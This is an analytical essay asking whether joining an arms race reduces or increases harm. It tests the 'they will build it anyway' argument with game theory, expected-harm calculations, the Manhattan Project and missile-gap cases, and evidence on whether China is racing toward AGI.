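# Does joining an arms race reduce or increase harm?

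## The argument for joining, premise by premise

In an arms race, two or more rivals build up or improve their weapons in response to one another. Britain and Germany competed in battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons for much of the Cold War. Some of the people who helped build such weapons thought them dreadful. They said they took part because a rival was going to build the weapon anyway, and it seemed less dangerous for both sides to have it than for only the rival to have it.

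Physicists who pressed for the first atomic bomb feared a German one. Advocates of the hydrogen bomb predicted near-certain catastrophe if the Soviet Union got it first, as Jervis (1978) recounts in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. People now make the same argument about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level AI, the step before superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite that recommendation as one sign that many Americans believe a race with China has already begun. Companies reason the same way. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of AI (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic CEO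 Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). In a critical commentary, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi takes him to believe that others will go ahead regardless.

Joining a race here means starting or continuing to build a weapon because a rival is building it or probably will. Abstaining means choosing not to build a weapon that one could build.

### The five premises

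Defenders of the strongest form of the argument concede that everyone would be better off if nobody had the weapon. They then need five premises to justify joining.

1. The rival will build the weapon.
2. Our abstaining would not change that.
3. Sole possession by the rival is worse than shared possession.
4. Our taking part does not itself add more harm than it prevents.
5. We can moderate or stop later.

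The claim that the rival will build is a forecast, and historians can compare past forecasts of this kind with what the rival was doing at the time. People often confuse it with a separate claim, that our abstaining would change nothing. If a rival builds only because we are building, the first claim is true but the second is false, because he would not have built if we had abstained. Testing the second claim means asking whether one side's build-up drives the other's, and what rivals did when a state held back.

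Whether a rival's monopoly on a technology is worse than shared possession depends on what the rival would do with the monopoly and how safe a standoff would be. American officials argued over both questions when deciding whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. The comparison is least certain for a shared-risk technology, meaning one whose failure can harm everyone, including its builder, no matter who builds it.

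Joining an arms race can itself cause harm through accidents, haste and imitation by third countries. It therefore matters how much speed reduces safety, and whether a weaker weapon would have been enough. The promise to moderate or stop later is a prediction about the joiners' own behaviour, which can be tested by checking whether builders have traded programmes away in negotiations or steered them from within. Scientists and firms rely heavily on this promise, usually adding that someone else would do the work if they refused.

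Some of these premises matter more to the argument than others. If we turn out to be unable to stop later, joining does more harm than its defenders said, but it might still be the lesser evil. If our abstaining would have kept the rival from building, the defenders' main premise is false.

All five premises also assume that the weapon will work. In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz examined the case for an American race to build an AI powerful enough to let one state dominate the world. He divided it into four claims: that such an AI is possible, that American dominance would be good, that the United States can achieve it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying is its best option even if rivals respond in kind. He found that advocates usually argue only for the last claim and treat the others as background assumptions.

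### Four options

A state usually has at least four choices, though most statements of the argument include only two, to build or not to build. The state can abstain. It can build a weaker version, with less destructive power, reach or autonomy than it could achieve. It can match the rival. It can also try to build the most powerful version it can before the rival has anything comparable.

The five premises support these options unevenly. If the danger is a rival's monopoly, matching the rival removes it, and a weaker version may too. Trying to get the strongest version first means seeking a monopoly of our own, which is a different goal and needs a different defence. People often show only that having nothing would be too dangerous, but conclude that we must have the most powerful version first.

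A state that abstains can still build later. Jervis points out that if a state can survive being cheated or briefly overtaken, it can wait to see what its rival does before building. Opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb believed that the United States was secure enough to wait. The risk of abstaining therefore depends on how much harm a state would suffer if it fell behind.

### Why rivals race

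In Jervis's standard account of the security dilemma, much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect it without threatening the neighbours, but a navy large enough to guard a country's shipping can also raid another country's coast and cut off its trade, whatever the navy was built for.

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints in part, gives a small example of the dilemma. W. G. Nicholson was weighing whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The table below shows his payoffs.

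| | Russia does not build | Russia builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain does not build** | (no entry) | Russia gains a considerable offensive advantage |
| **Britain builds** | Britain gains a considerable defensive advantage | The advantages cancel out, and Britain has spent a good deal of money |

Nicholson favoured building the railway, which he called defensive when it was British and offensive when it was Russian. A Russian officer could have made the same argument with the labels reversed. Nicholson also never considered the case in which neither side builds, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

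With that cell filled in, the situation can be either of two games. Each cell in the two tables below gives A's ranking of the outcome and then B's, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The first game is the prisoner's dilemma.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example in which building a weapon lowers a side's payoff by 1, and a side that builds alone can take 2 from the other. Building alone then yields 1, mutual restraint 0, mutual building −1, and being the only side without the weapon −2. Side A does better by building whether side B holds back (1 against 0) or builds (−1 against −2), and the same is true for B. So both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports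 that critics of a moratorium on superintelligence describe the AI race in these terms. In their view, a mutual halt might suit everyone, but each state gains by continuing whatever the other does.

The second game is the assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other restrains. It is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit.

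| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A builds** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

The only change is that the top two outcomes have swapped ranks, so A now prefers mutual restraint to a monopoly and builds only out of fear that B will. The game has two stable outcomes, in which both hold back or both build. Which one occurs depends on what each player expects the other to do.

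An observer cannot tell which game two states are in by watching them arm, because in either game a government that expects its rival to arm will arm too, and will probably give the same reasons. A little suspicion can also start an arms race between states that would both prefer restraint. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, modelled governments that differ in their readiness to arm and cannot see one another's motives. Suppose 1 per cent of governments would arm no matter what. Those that would arm at a 1 per cent risk of facing an armed rival then arm too. If they make up another 3 per cent, the risk rises to 4 per cent, so governments that would have tolerated 3 per cent arm as well. If governments are uncertain enough about how inclined the other side is to arm, this can continue until every government arms, even though hardly any wanted to.

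Surveys suggest that something similar happened late in the Cold War. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) compared the prisoner's dilemma with survey answers from the US Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet elite. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) added estimates of the two superpowers' preferences by members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset. Plous concluded that the race had become a "perceptual dilemma", in which each side most preferred mutual reductions but believed that the other most preferred to arm alone. He granted that the two sides' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. Third parties' guesses about what Soviet leaders wanted are indirect evidence, so the finding deserves some caution.

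Whether talks can help prevent an arms race depends on which game describes the situation. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, if governments that always arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which non-binding talks bring the chance of an arms race close to zero. In a prisoner's dilemma, such talks have no effect, because each side prefers to build no matter what the other says.

The technology can also turn a race from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds a probability *p* that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, which would be a disaster for everyone. Suppose winning is worth *W*, disaster is worth −*D*, and mutual restraint is worth zero. Building alone is then worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is better than mutual restraint only if *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is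 good, that threshold is 10 per cent. Above the threshold, the race is an assurance game. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) pictures cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do. The other cities' hurry is not evidence about what is inside the horses.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, holds that neither game is usually an adequate model of the conflicts to which scholars apply it. The two-by-two tables above are also symmetric, though rivals often aren't. In one region of Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader does best to pause for fear of catastrophe, while the laggard does best to race even if the leader abstains, because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

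### A test for harm

The games concern what each side wants. Whether joining reduces harm is a further question, and a simple comparison of expected harms makes its parts visible. Let *q*₀ be the chance that the rival builds if we abstain, and *q*₁ the chance that the rival builds if we join. Count the harm as zero if nobody builds, and assume that we succeed if we try. Joining reduces expected harm only if

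*q*₀ × (harm of sole rival possession) > *q*₁ × (harm of shared possession) + (1 − *q*₁) × (harm of our sole possession).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sole possession by the rival does 100 units of harm, shared possession 40 and our own sole possession 20. Suppose also that the rival builds with probability 0.9 if we join and *q*₀ if we abstain. Joining then has an expected harm of 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 38, and abstaining has an expected harm of 100 × *q*₀. Joining therefore reduces expected harm only if *q*₀ is above 0.38.

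The next table keeps the same invented harms and varies the two probabilities.

| Chance the rival builds if we abstain (*q*₀) | Chance the rival builds if we join (*q*₁) | Expected harm of abstaining | Expected harm of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 30 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 30 | 26 |

If a rival has a 30 per cent chance of building and our programme doesn't change that chance, the programme reduces expected harm from 30 to 26. If the programme raises the chance to 90 per cent, it increases expected harm from 30 to 38. The weapons and the damage they do are the same in both cases, and only the rival's response differs.

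The figures for harm should reflect the drawbacks of joining and the hope of stopping later. If two hurried programmes make an accident more likely than one, the harm figure of 40 for shared possession is too low. In an earlier essay for Time, Grace imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than Bob. But Bob may well sprint too, which would put two runners on the ice. If the harm of shared possession is 100, as bad as a rival's monopoly, joining helps only if *q*₀ is above 0.92. Each of the four options also has its own figures. A weaker version might provoke less but also give less protection, so a calculation that favours matching the rival doesn't show whether racing for the strongest version would reduce harm.

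The test counts harm to everyone. A government that considers only harm to its own citizens may count its own monopoly as a gain, so joining will look better to it than it is for the world.

Saying that a rival will build the weapon "anyway" sets *q*₀ to 1. It also sets *q*₁ to 1, because a rival who will build regardless of what we do will build if we join. The test then depends only on whether shared possession is less harmful than a rival's monopoly, and for most weapons most people will say it is. This assumption excludes, without argument, the possibilities that our programme provokes the rival and that an offer of mutual restraint might work. Nicholson got the same effect by leaving out a case. Grace describes a similar step in talk of an AI race, where people give up on coordinating with the other players because they presume those players are immovably committed to winning.

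Evidence that the rival would race "anyway" is also harder to get than it looks. Once we have joined, we can observe only *q*₁, how the rival acts when we build. To estimate *q*₀, we would need to know how he would have acted had we held back. If he starts a crash programme after we start ours, that is equally consistent with his always having intended to and with our having provoked him. Mateusz reports that advocates of an American AI race commonly say China would race anyway. He found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party that it sought an AI of that power, and he warned that an American crash programme might create the race it was meant to answer. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, *q*₀ in that case is some way below 1, and the argument for joining has to succeed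 on the harder comparison.

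## Will the rival build it anyway?

American scientists twice helped to start a crash weapons programme because they wrongly believed that a totalitarian enemy was racing them. The first case involved a German atomic bomb and the second involved the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Belfield (2022) describes both in *Are you really in a race?*, drawing mostly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear strategy before he became a critic of it.

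### The German bomb

The physicist Leó Szilárd conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. He also urged other physicists to keep quiet about fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that a 2015 study by Grace found this campaign had at best limited or ambiguous success. German scientists had achieved fission first, and Szilárd came to believe he was racing Hitler. In August 1939, a month before Germany invaded Poland, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to press for an American programme. According to Ellsberg, the physicists dreaded even a temporary German monopoly.

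Roosevelt approved the programme on 9 October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year.

Germany's leaders considered a comparable effort and decided against it in June 1942. Belfield gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany was also short of raw materials and labour, and needed both for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist, could not rule out that a fission explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The time estimate looks sensible in hindsight. It would have put a German bomb between mid-1945 and mid-1946, after Germany's surrender in May 1945.

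None of these reasons had anything to do with what the Americans were doing. From June 1942, Germany was unlikely to build a bomb whether or not the United States did, so the Manhattan Project neither provoked nor prevented a German bomb.

In October 1941 the Allies could not have known about the German decision, because the Germans had not yet made it. According to Belfield, accurate information came in 1944. That autumn, more than two years after the German decision, the physicist Joseph Rotblat heard from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter, and he left the project. One reader of Belfield's essay pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had access to the same information, and Belfield calls Rotblat the only one to resign. The United States dropped the bomb on Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany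 surrendered.

The decisions to start and to continue therefore need separate judgements. Another reader objected that Belfield was judging the decision to start with hindsight. This reader argued that a murderous regime might have been working on the bomb, so the scientists had to weigh the possible outcomes and were right to go ahead. Belfield largely agreed, and had written that they were "arguably right, ex ante".

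The test for harm shows how a mistaken forecast can still justify joining. Take the invented harms used earlier, which were 100 for a rival's monopoly, 40 for shared possession and 20 for our own monopoly. Suppose that our programme leaves the rival's chance of building, *q*, unchanged. Joining then reduces expected harm if

100*q* > 40*q* + 20(1 − *q*),

which means if *q* is above 25 per cent. Someone who thinks a Nazi monopoly would have been ten times as bad can replace the 100 with 1,000, and the threshold falls to about 2 per cent. In 1941 it would have taken great confidence to put the chance of a German bomb below that. But if *q* is zero, joining does 20 units of harm and abstaining does none, however terrible the monopoly would have been. Anyone who had heard Rotblat's news in 1944 should have put *q* close to zero. There were other reasons to finish the bomb, including the war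 with Japan, but the argument from the rival no longer applied.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. The United States had no successful ICBM test until November 1958. The Gaither Report, an official study of American defences, warned of a missile gap in November 1957, and forecasts of Soviet missile numbers peaked in the summer of 1958. Ellsberg recalled that the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, with thousands to follow. A force of that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, and with them the ability to strike back.

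Ellsberg and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, were sincere about this. He and another young analyst turned down RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect it.

In 1961 a new National Intelligence Estimate, the joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, all at one site. The United States had about forty.

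Part of the false evidence had come from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages". Analysts had inferred the rest from their knowledge that the Soviet Union could build hundreds of missiles and their belief that it wanted to dominate the world. Ellsberg saw that the true figure undermined that belief as well as the forecast, because the Soviet Union had had about three years to build a force able to disarm the United States and had not tried.

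A few years earlier, American analysts had made a similar mistake about aircraft. From 1954 to 1957, they estimated that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, hundreds of long-range bombers. Meanwhile, the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. According to Belfield, the Soviet Union had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, built 93 in all, and never fixed the design flaws that kept the plane from reaching the continental United States.

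Secrecy made the missile error harder to correct. Officials sidelined doubters in the Army and Navy, and they classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret, so few people learned that the gap did not exist. Correcting the forecast did not stop the programme. Belfield notes that the United States did not slow its ICBM build-up between 1960 and 1962, and he suspects that stopping a sprint is harder than not starting one.

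### What the sprints changed

Belfield concludes that both sprints mainly brought dangerous weapons forward. He thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and the missile gap may have brought ICBMs forward by about five years. He argues that the United States would not have sprinted without the many experts who called for it and then did the work, and that spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have been hard to justify in peacetime. He says the Soviet Union caught up within four years of the war only because it had spied on the Manhattan Project. If the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death in 1953, countries might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it.

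The estimated delays are guesses. A ten-year delay to the bomb assumes that no other government would have started a serious programme in the meantime, and that the Cold War would not have given Washington the motive that Hitler did. If Moscow had started first, American restraint might have ended in the Soviet monopoly that Americans later feared. The five-year figure for missiles is slightly better supported, because Belfield takes it from the date when the Soviet build-up began. But nobody knows when that build-up would have begun if the United States had held back, and Belfield accepts that missile technology would have advanced anyway. The evidence does support the narrower claim that neither sprint prevented the danger that had justified it, because the rival was not trying to build what the Americans feared.

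Two mistaken sprints also don't show that such mistakes are typical. A reader complained that Belfield had built his lessons on cases that fitted them and passed quickly over the others. Belfield conceded that he might have selected his cases for their outcome, and said he had meant to write a cautionary tale. He called the question open, but suggested that exaggeration could be expected to be the more common error because governments are fearful, and armed services and their suppliers get more money when the threat looks bigger.

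Governments also underestimate their rivals. American officials had estimated that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. A government relying on that estimate would have thought it could safely wait several years longer than it could. Belfield mentions the battleship race before the First World War as a possible case in which states judged their rivals correctly. The Soviet Union overestimated its rival in the 1970s, when it expanded its biological weapons programme partly because it wrongly assumed that the United States was cheating on the treaty that banned such weapons.

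The Soviet bomb of 1949 is hard to use as evidence for "they will build it anyway", however, because the Soviet Union drew on American work to build it. The forecast that it would build a bomb was right, and it did so sooner than expected, but we can't infer from its speed how fast it would have gone without the Manhattan Project.

### When many could build

People often predict, with no particular rival in mind, that "someone" will build a weapon. This can be likely even if each potential builder will probably abstain. If five actors each have a 20 per cent chance of building, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one builds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

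| Independent actors, each with a 20% chance | Chance that at least one builds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

Even if each actor is unlikely to build something dangerous, the chance that at least one will do so grows with the number of actors. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 research projects in 37 countries aimed at human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Several of the groups behind them dismissed worries about safety. If each project had an independent 1 per cent chance of building something dangerous, the chance that at least one would do so is just over half. Rendall and colleagues connect this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides for everybody because many actors can each take a risky step alone and they disagree about how risky it is.

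But this calculation assumes that the five actors' decisions are independent. Suppose instead that all five are waiting for the same event, such as proof that the weapon works, and that each will build if it happens and not otherwise. If the event has a 20 per cent chance of happening, the chance that at least one actor builds is also only 20 per cent. In a less extreme case, the weapon has an even chance of looking feasible. Each actor has a 40 per cent chance of building it if it looks feasible and never builds it otherwise. Each actor still has a 20 per cent chance of building overall, but the chance that at least one builds is 46 per cent.

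Dependence between actors' decisions can also raise the chance that somebody builds. If there is room for only one builder, and each refusal passes the opportunity to the next actor, somebody may be certain to build even though each actor has only a 20 per cent chance of being the one. Scientists and firms who say others would replace them have something like this in mind.

How the others would respond matters most to someone deciding whether to join. Suppose four other actors each have a 20 per cent chance of building if we build, but only a 5 per cent chance if we hold back. The chance that at least one of them builds is then 59 per cent if we build and 19 per cent if we hold back. Anyone who cited the 59 per cent to justify our programme would be citing a risk that the programme had helped to create.

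The assumption that someone else will build a weapon can be badly wrong. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all had reasons to want an atomic bomb in the Second World War, but by Belfield's account none of them ran a serious programme during the war. Their decisions were probably not independent, since the war put heavy demands on the materials and labour of all three.

AI developers depend on one another in a different way, because they learn from whoever is ahead. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives several examples. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek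 released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Developers also use distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Some technologies don't spread like this. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Much of the knowledge in those fields lies in factories and in skills that are hard to write down. AI research spreads more easily, and stricter security may do little to change that. Hatz describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument, based on Soviet spying at Los Alamos, that even wartime secrecy would leave rival AI teams close behind the leader.

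Copying makes it more likely that a rival will have the technology soon after we do, but copying is much weaker evidence that the rival would have built it without us.

### Is China racing?

Americans who want to sprint towards AGI or superintelligence usually name China as the rival. The Chinese government wants to lead in AI, and in 2017 it announced that China should be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 (Chatham House, *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, 2026). Some Chinese companies also say they are trying to build AGI. People disagree about whether the Chinese state is making a concentrated effort to build it, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

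Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of advanced AI at the University of Cambridge, rejects the claim that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. In a 2026 book chapter called "The most dangerous fiction", which Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls this claim "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

He and Kristy Loke had laid out much of the evidence in The Wire China in September 2025. Most of China's influential policy advisers, they wrote, doubted that AGI was close. The country's top leaders had not made it a national target, and there was no sign of major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project. Beijing was focused on spreading existing AI through the economy. With official encouragement, Chinese companies were also giving away their best models for others to use and adapt, which is hard to reconcile with a secret effort to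 reach AGI first. In Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's view, American companies were racing one another to AGI and using China to justify it.

Later reporting largely agrees about Beijing's priorities. In March 2026, Kyle Chan argued in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers were competing on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical machines. He named the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions who talked about AGI. In testimony to Congress the next month, Chan attributed this pattern partly to Beijing's policy and partly to a shortage of computing power and capital. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also describes Chinese officials as focused on domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer.

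The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025) makes the opposing case by tracing AGI through eight years of Chinese policy. The 2017 national AI plan listed general AI models and theory among its research subjects. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute for general artificial intelligence, and in 2023 the city published measures for reaching AGI. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Four months later the government tied AI to national targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. On this reading, spreading AI through the economy and pushing towards AGI are two parts of one strategy, so evidence of the first does not count against the second.

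That last point weakens any argument that infers a lack of interest in AGI from a focus on adoption. The Jamestown article's city-level evidence is explicit, but its case about the national leadership relies more on interpretation. It notes that Xi's 2018 speech to the Politburo did not use the term AGI, and it treats his 2025 remarks as a "tacit endorsement". Some of the local "general AI" projects it lists were competitions for industrial applications. The evidence shows that the government wants general AI and funds research on it, but not that it is running a crash programme.

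Chinese companies moved further in 2026. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with American ones on AI that improves itself. By November, the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese discussion. jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies now expected AGI but not superintelligence. If so, they may build towards superintelligence without expecting it.

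People also disagree about how close Chinese AI is to American AI. The release of the Kimi K3 model in July 2026 strengthened what Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) calls a growing perception that China has gone beyond catching up. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones on general measures of ability. Qian thinks Americans mistake Chinese ambitions and resources for achievements. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips that would turn the power into AI. And of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. The missile analysts had also treated what a rival could do, or said it would do, as a sign of what it was doing. In the AI case, though, a lag of a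 few months makes China less likely to get there first but doesn't prevent it from building the same thing.

Some people who warn that China is racing also stand to gain from the warning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes how technology companies used the story of a race to seek military partnerships and lighter regulation. It acknowledges that some people telling this story believe it. A self-interested warning can still be true, but the missile gap is a good reason to ask for evidence from someone who doesn't profit from the answer.

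A hidden programme is possible, since the Manhattan Project was secret and the Allies took more than two years to learn that Germany had decided against a similar programme. Belfield suggested looking for signs such as leading researchers who stop publishing, large unexplained concentrations of computing power, and jumps in government spending. Rendall and colleagues did not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They noted that American policy did not fit an all-out race either, since the United States had loosened limits on selling advanced chips to China.

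Official statements in November 2026 were mixed. An article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. It did not call for a slowdown, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view. A few days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Donald Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and promised to block any attempt to stifle it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A Chinese official could quote that promise to argue that the United States would build superintelligence anyway, although Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails".

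The strength of the first premise therefore depends on who is using it. An American company that says its competitors will build AGI has good evidence if it means other American companies, which are openly trying. An American government that says the same of China can cite Chinese companies that want AGI and a state that supports them, but not a national sprint. Amodei put the worry more carefully in September 2026, in a passage that Qian quotes. He wrote that Chinese projects would pull ahead if the United States slowed down by more than its current lead. That would require Chinese developers to keep up their pace with fewer American advances to learn from, and so far they have always had an American frontier to follow.

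## Does joining make the rival build more?

The second premise of the argument for joining is that our abstaining would not change what the rival does. In the test for harm, this means the rival is as likely to build if we abstain (*q*₀) as if we join (*q*₁). People reject the premise for opposite reasons. Some think joining frightens the rival into building, which makes *q*₁ higher than *q*₀. Others think our weakness tempts it to build, which makes *q*₁ lower.

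Whether joining reduces harm doesn't always depend on who is right. With the invented harms used earlier (100 for a rival's monopoly, 40 for shared possession and 20 for our own monopoly), joining has an expected harm of 20 + 20*q*₁, and abstaining has an expected harm of 100*q*₀. Joining does less harm if *q*₀ is above 0.4, even if it makes the rival certain to build, and more harm if *q*₀ is below 0.2, even if it makes the rival certain not to. Between those values, the answer depends on how the rival responds. At a *q*₀ of 0.3, for example, joining reduces harm only if it leaves the rival less than 50 per cent likely to build.

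This calculation treats building as a yes-or-no choice. A rival who already has the weapon can also respond by building more of it, or a better kind, which makes it more harmful for both sides to have the weapon. Most of the Cold War evidence is about this kind of response.

### Fear and ambition

States that want only security can still fuel competition and sour their relations, a process Jervis called the "spiral model." *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation. If what protects one state endangers another, the second has good reason to respond even if it has misunderstood nothing. Misunderstanding makes the spiral worse. Jervis thought states underestimate how much they threaten others, so each tends to mistake the other's response for aggression.

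The deterrence account assumes that the rival wants to expand and will press forward as long as he expects to lose little by it. On this account, restraint encourages him, and a state keeps the peace by arming quickly enough that he would lose too much by attacking.

Each account may be right about a different rival. A heavily armed state may be an aggressor, but Jervis points out that it may also be an insecure state that would reduce its arms if others conciliated it and confront them in return if they confronted it. The same policy could then calm one rival and embolden another, and governments often have little evidence besides a rival's weapons to tell which kind it is.

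Two examples from between the world wars show governments inferring a rival's intentions from the arms it wants. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70 per cent of America's strength in heavy cruisers, and the United States would accept only 60. Japan's spokesman said this insistence made it look as if the Americans wanted to keep the ability to attack. American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its own waters, whatever their government intended. In January 1939 Mussolini assured the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what it wanted more arms for. He was right to be suspicious, but the same inference can start an arms spiral when the other side is arming only because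 it is nervous.

### When arming looks like a threat

How much a build-up alarms others depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Jervis says attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The balance between attack and defence affects how much a state must spend to offset what its rival buys, and whether it would gain by striking first in a crisis.

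Even when governments are equally fearful, the cost of offsetting a rival's spending can determine whether an arms race dies out or keeps growing. Suppose, with invented figures, that each state needs to spend 50 cents to offset each dollar its rival adds. If one side adds $100 million, the other answers with $50 million, the first with $25 million, and so on, until the race dies out at a total of about $200 million. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.20 instead, the answers are $120 million, $144 million and $173 million, and they keep growing until one side runs out of money or changes policy.

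How rivals respond also depends on whether they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Forts, for example, cannot be moved into a neighbour's territory. Russia adopted a wider railway gauge than its neighbours, which made it harder to supply an invasion in either direction. At the interwar disarmament conferences, most countries could agree that heavy tanks and large mobile guns were especially useful to an attacker, because they could break through fortifications.

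Many weapons are harder to classify as offensive or defensive. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga remarked that it depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive. Even forts can help an aggressor by protecting one border while he attacks across another. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied to such doubts that many cases were still clearly on one side or the other, even if the boundary was blurred.

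Jervis combined the two factors into four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | States that want only safety have to arm like aggressors | Arming alarms others, but by less than it protects |
| **Offensive and defensive weapons differ** | States can arm without threatening others, but aggression may still pay | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, so buying them gives an aggressor away |

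He thought that most periods in history resembled the top right cell. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, because its leaders expected attackers to win quickly and with few losses. In fact, trenches and machine guns had given defence an overwhelming advantage. If the leaders had understood this, Europe would have been in the bottom right. How a rival responds to our arming therefore depends on his beliefs about the weapons, which may be mistaken.

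Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". In Jervis's scheme, a missile that can only destroy cities counts as defensive because it is useful for almost nothing but retaliation, since using it first would bring ruin in return. A system that shields a country's own cities, or one accurate enough to destroy the enemy's missiles in their silos, counts as offensive because it threatens the enemy's ability to retaliate.

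Missiles on submarines came closest to being purely defensive. When Jervis wrote in 1978, they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they were not the main weapon for hunting other submarines. One side could build as many as it liked without giving the other a military reason to respond. Critics objected that allies might still count missiles and conclude that the side with fewer had lost its resolve, and that a state with more missiles could fight a slow war of attrition. Jervis replied that both dangers depended heavily on what people believed about nuclear superiority, and that American statements had done much to shape those beliefs.

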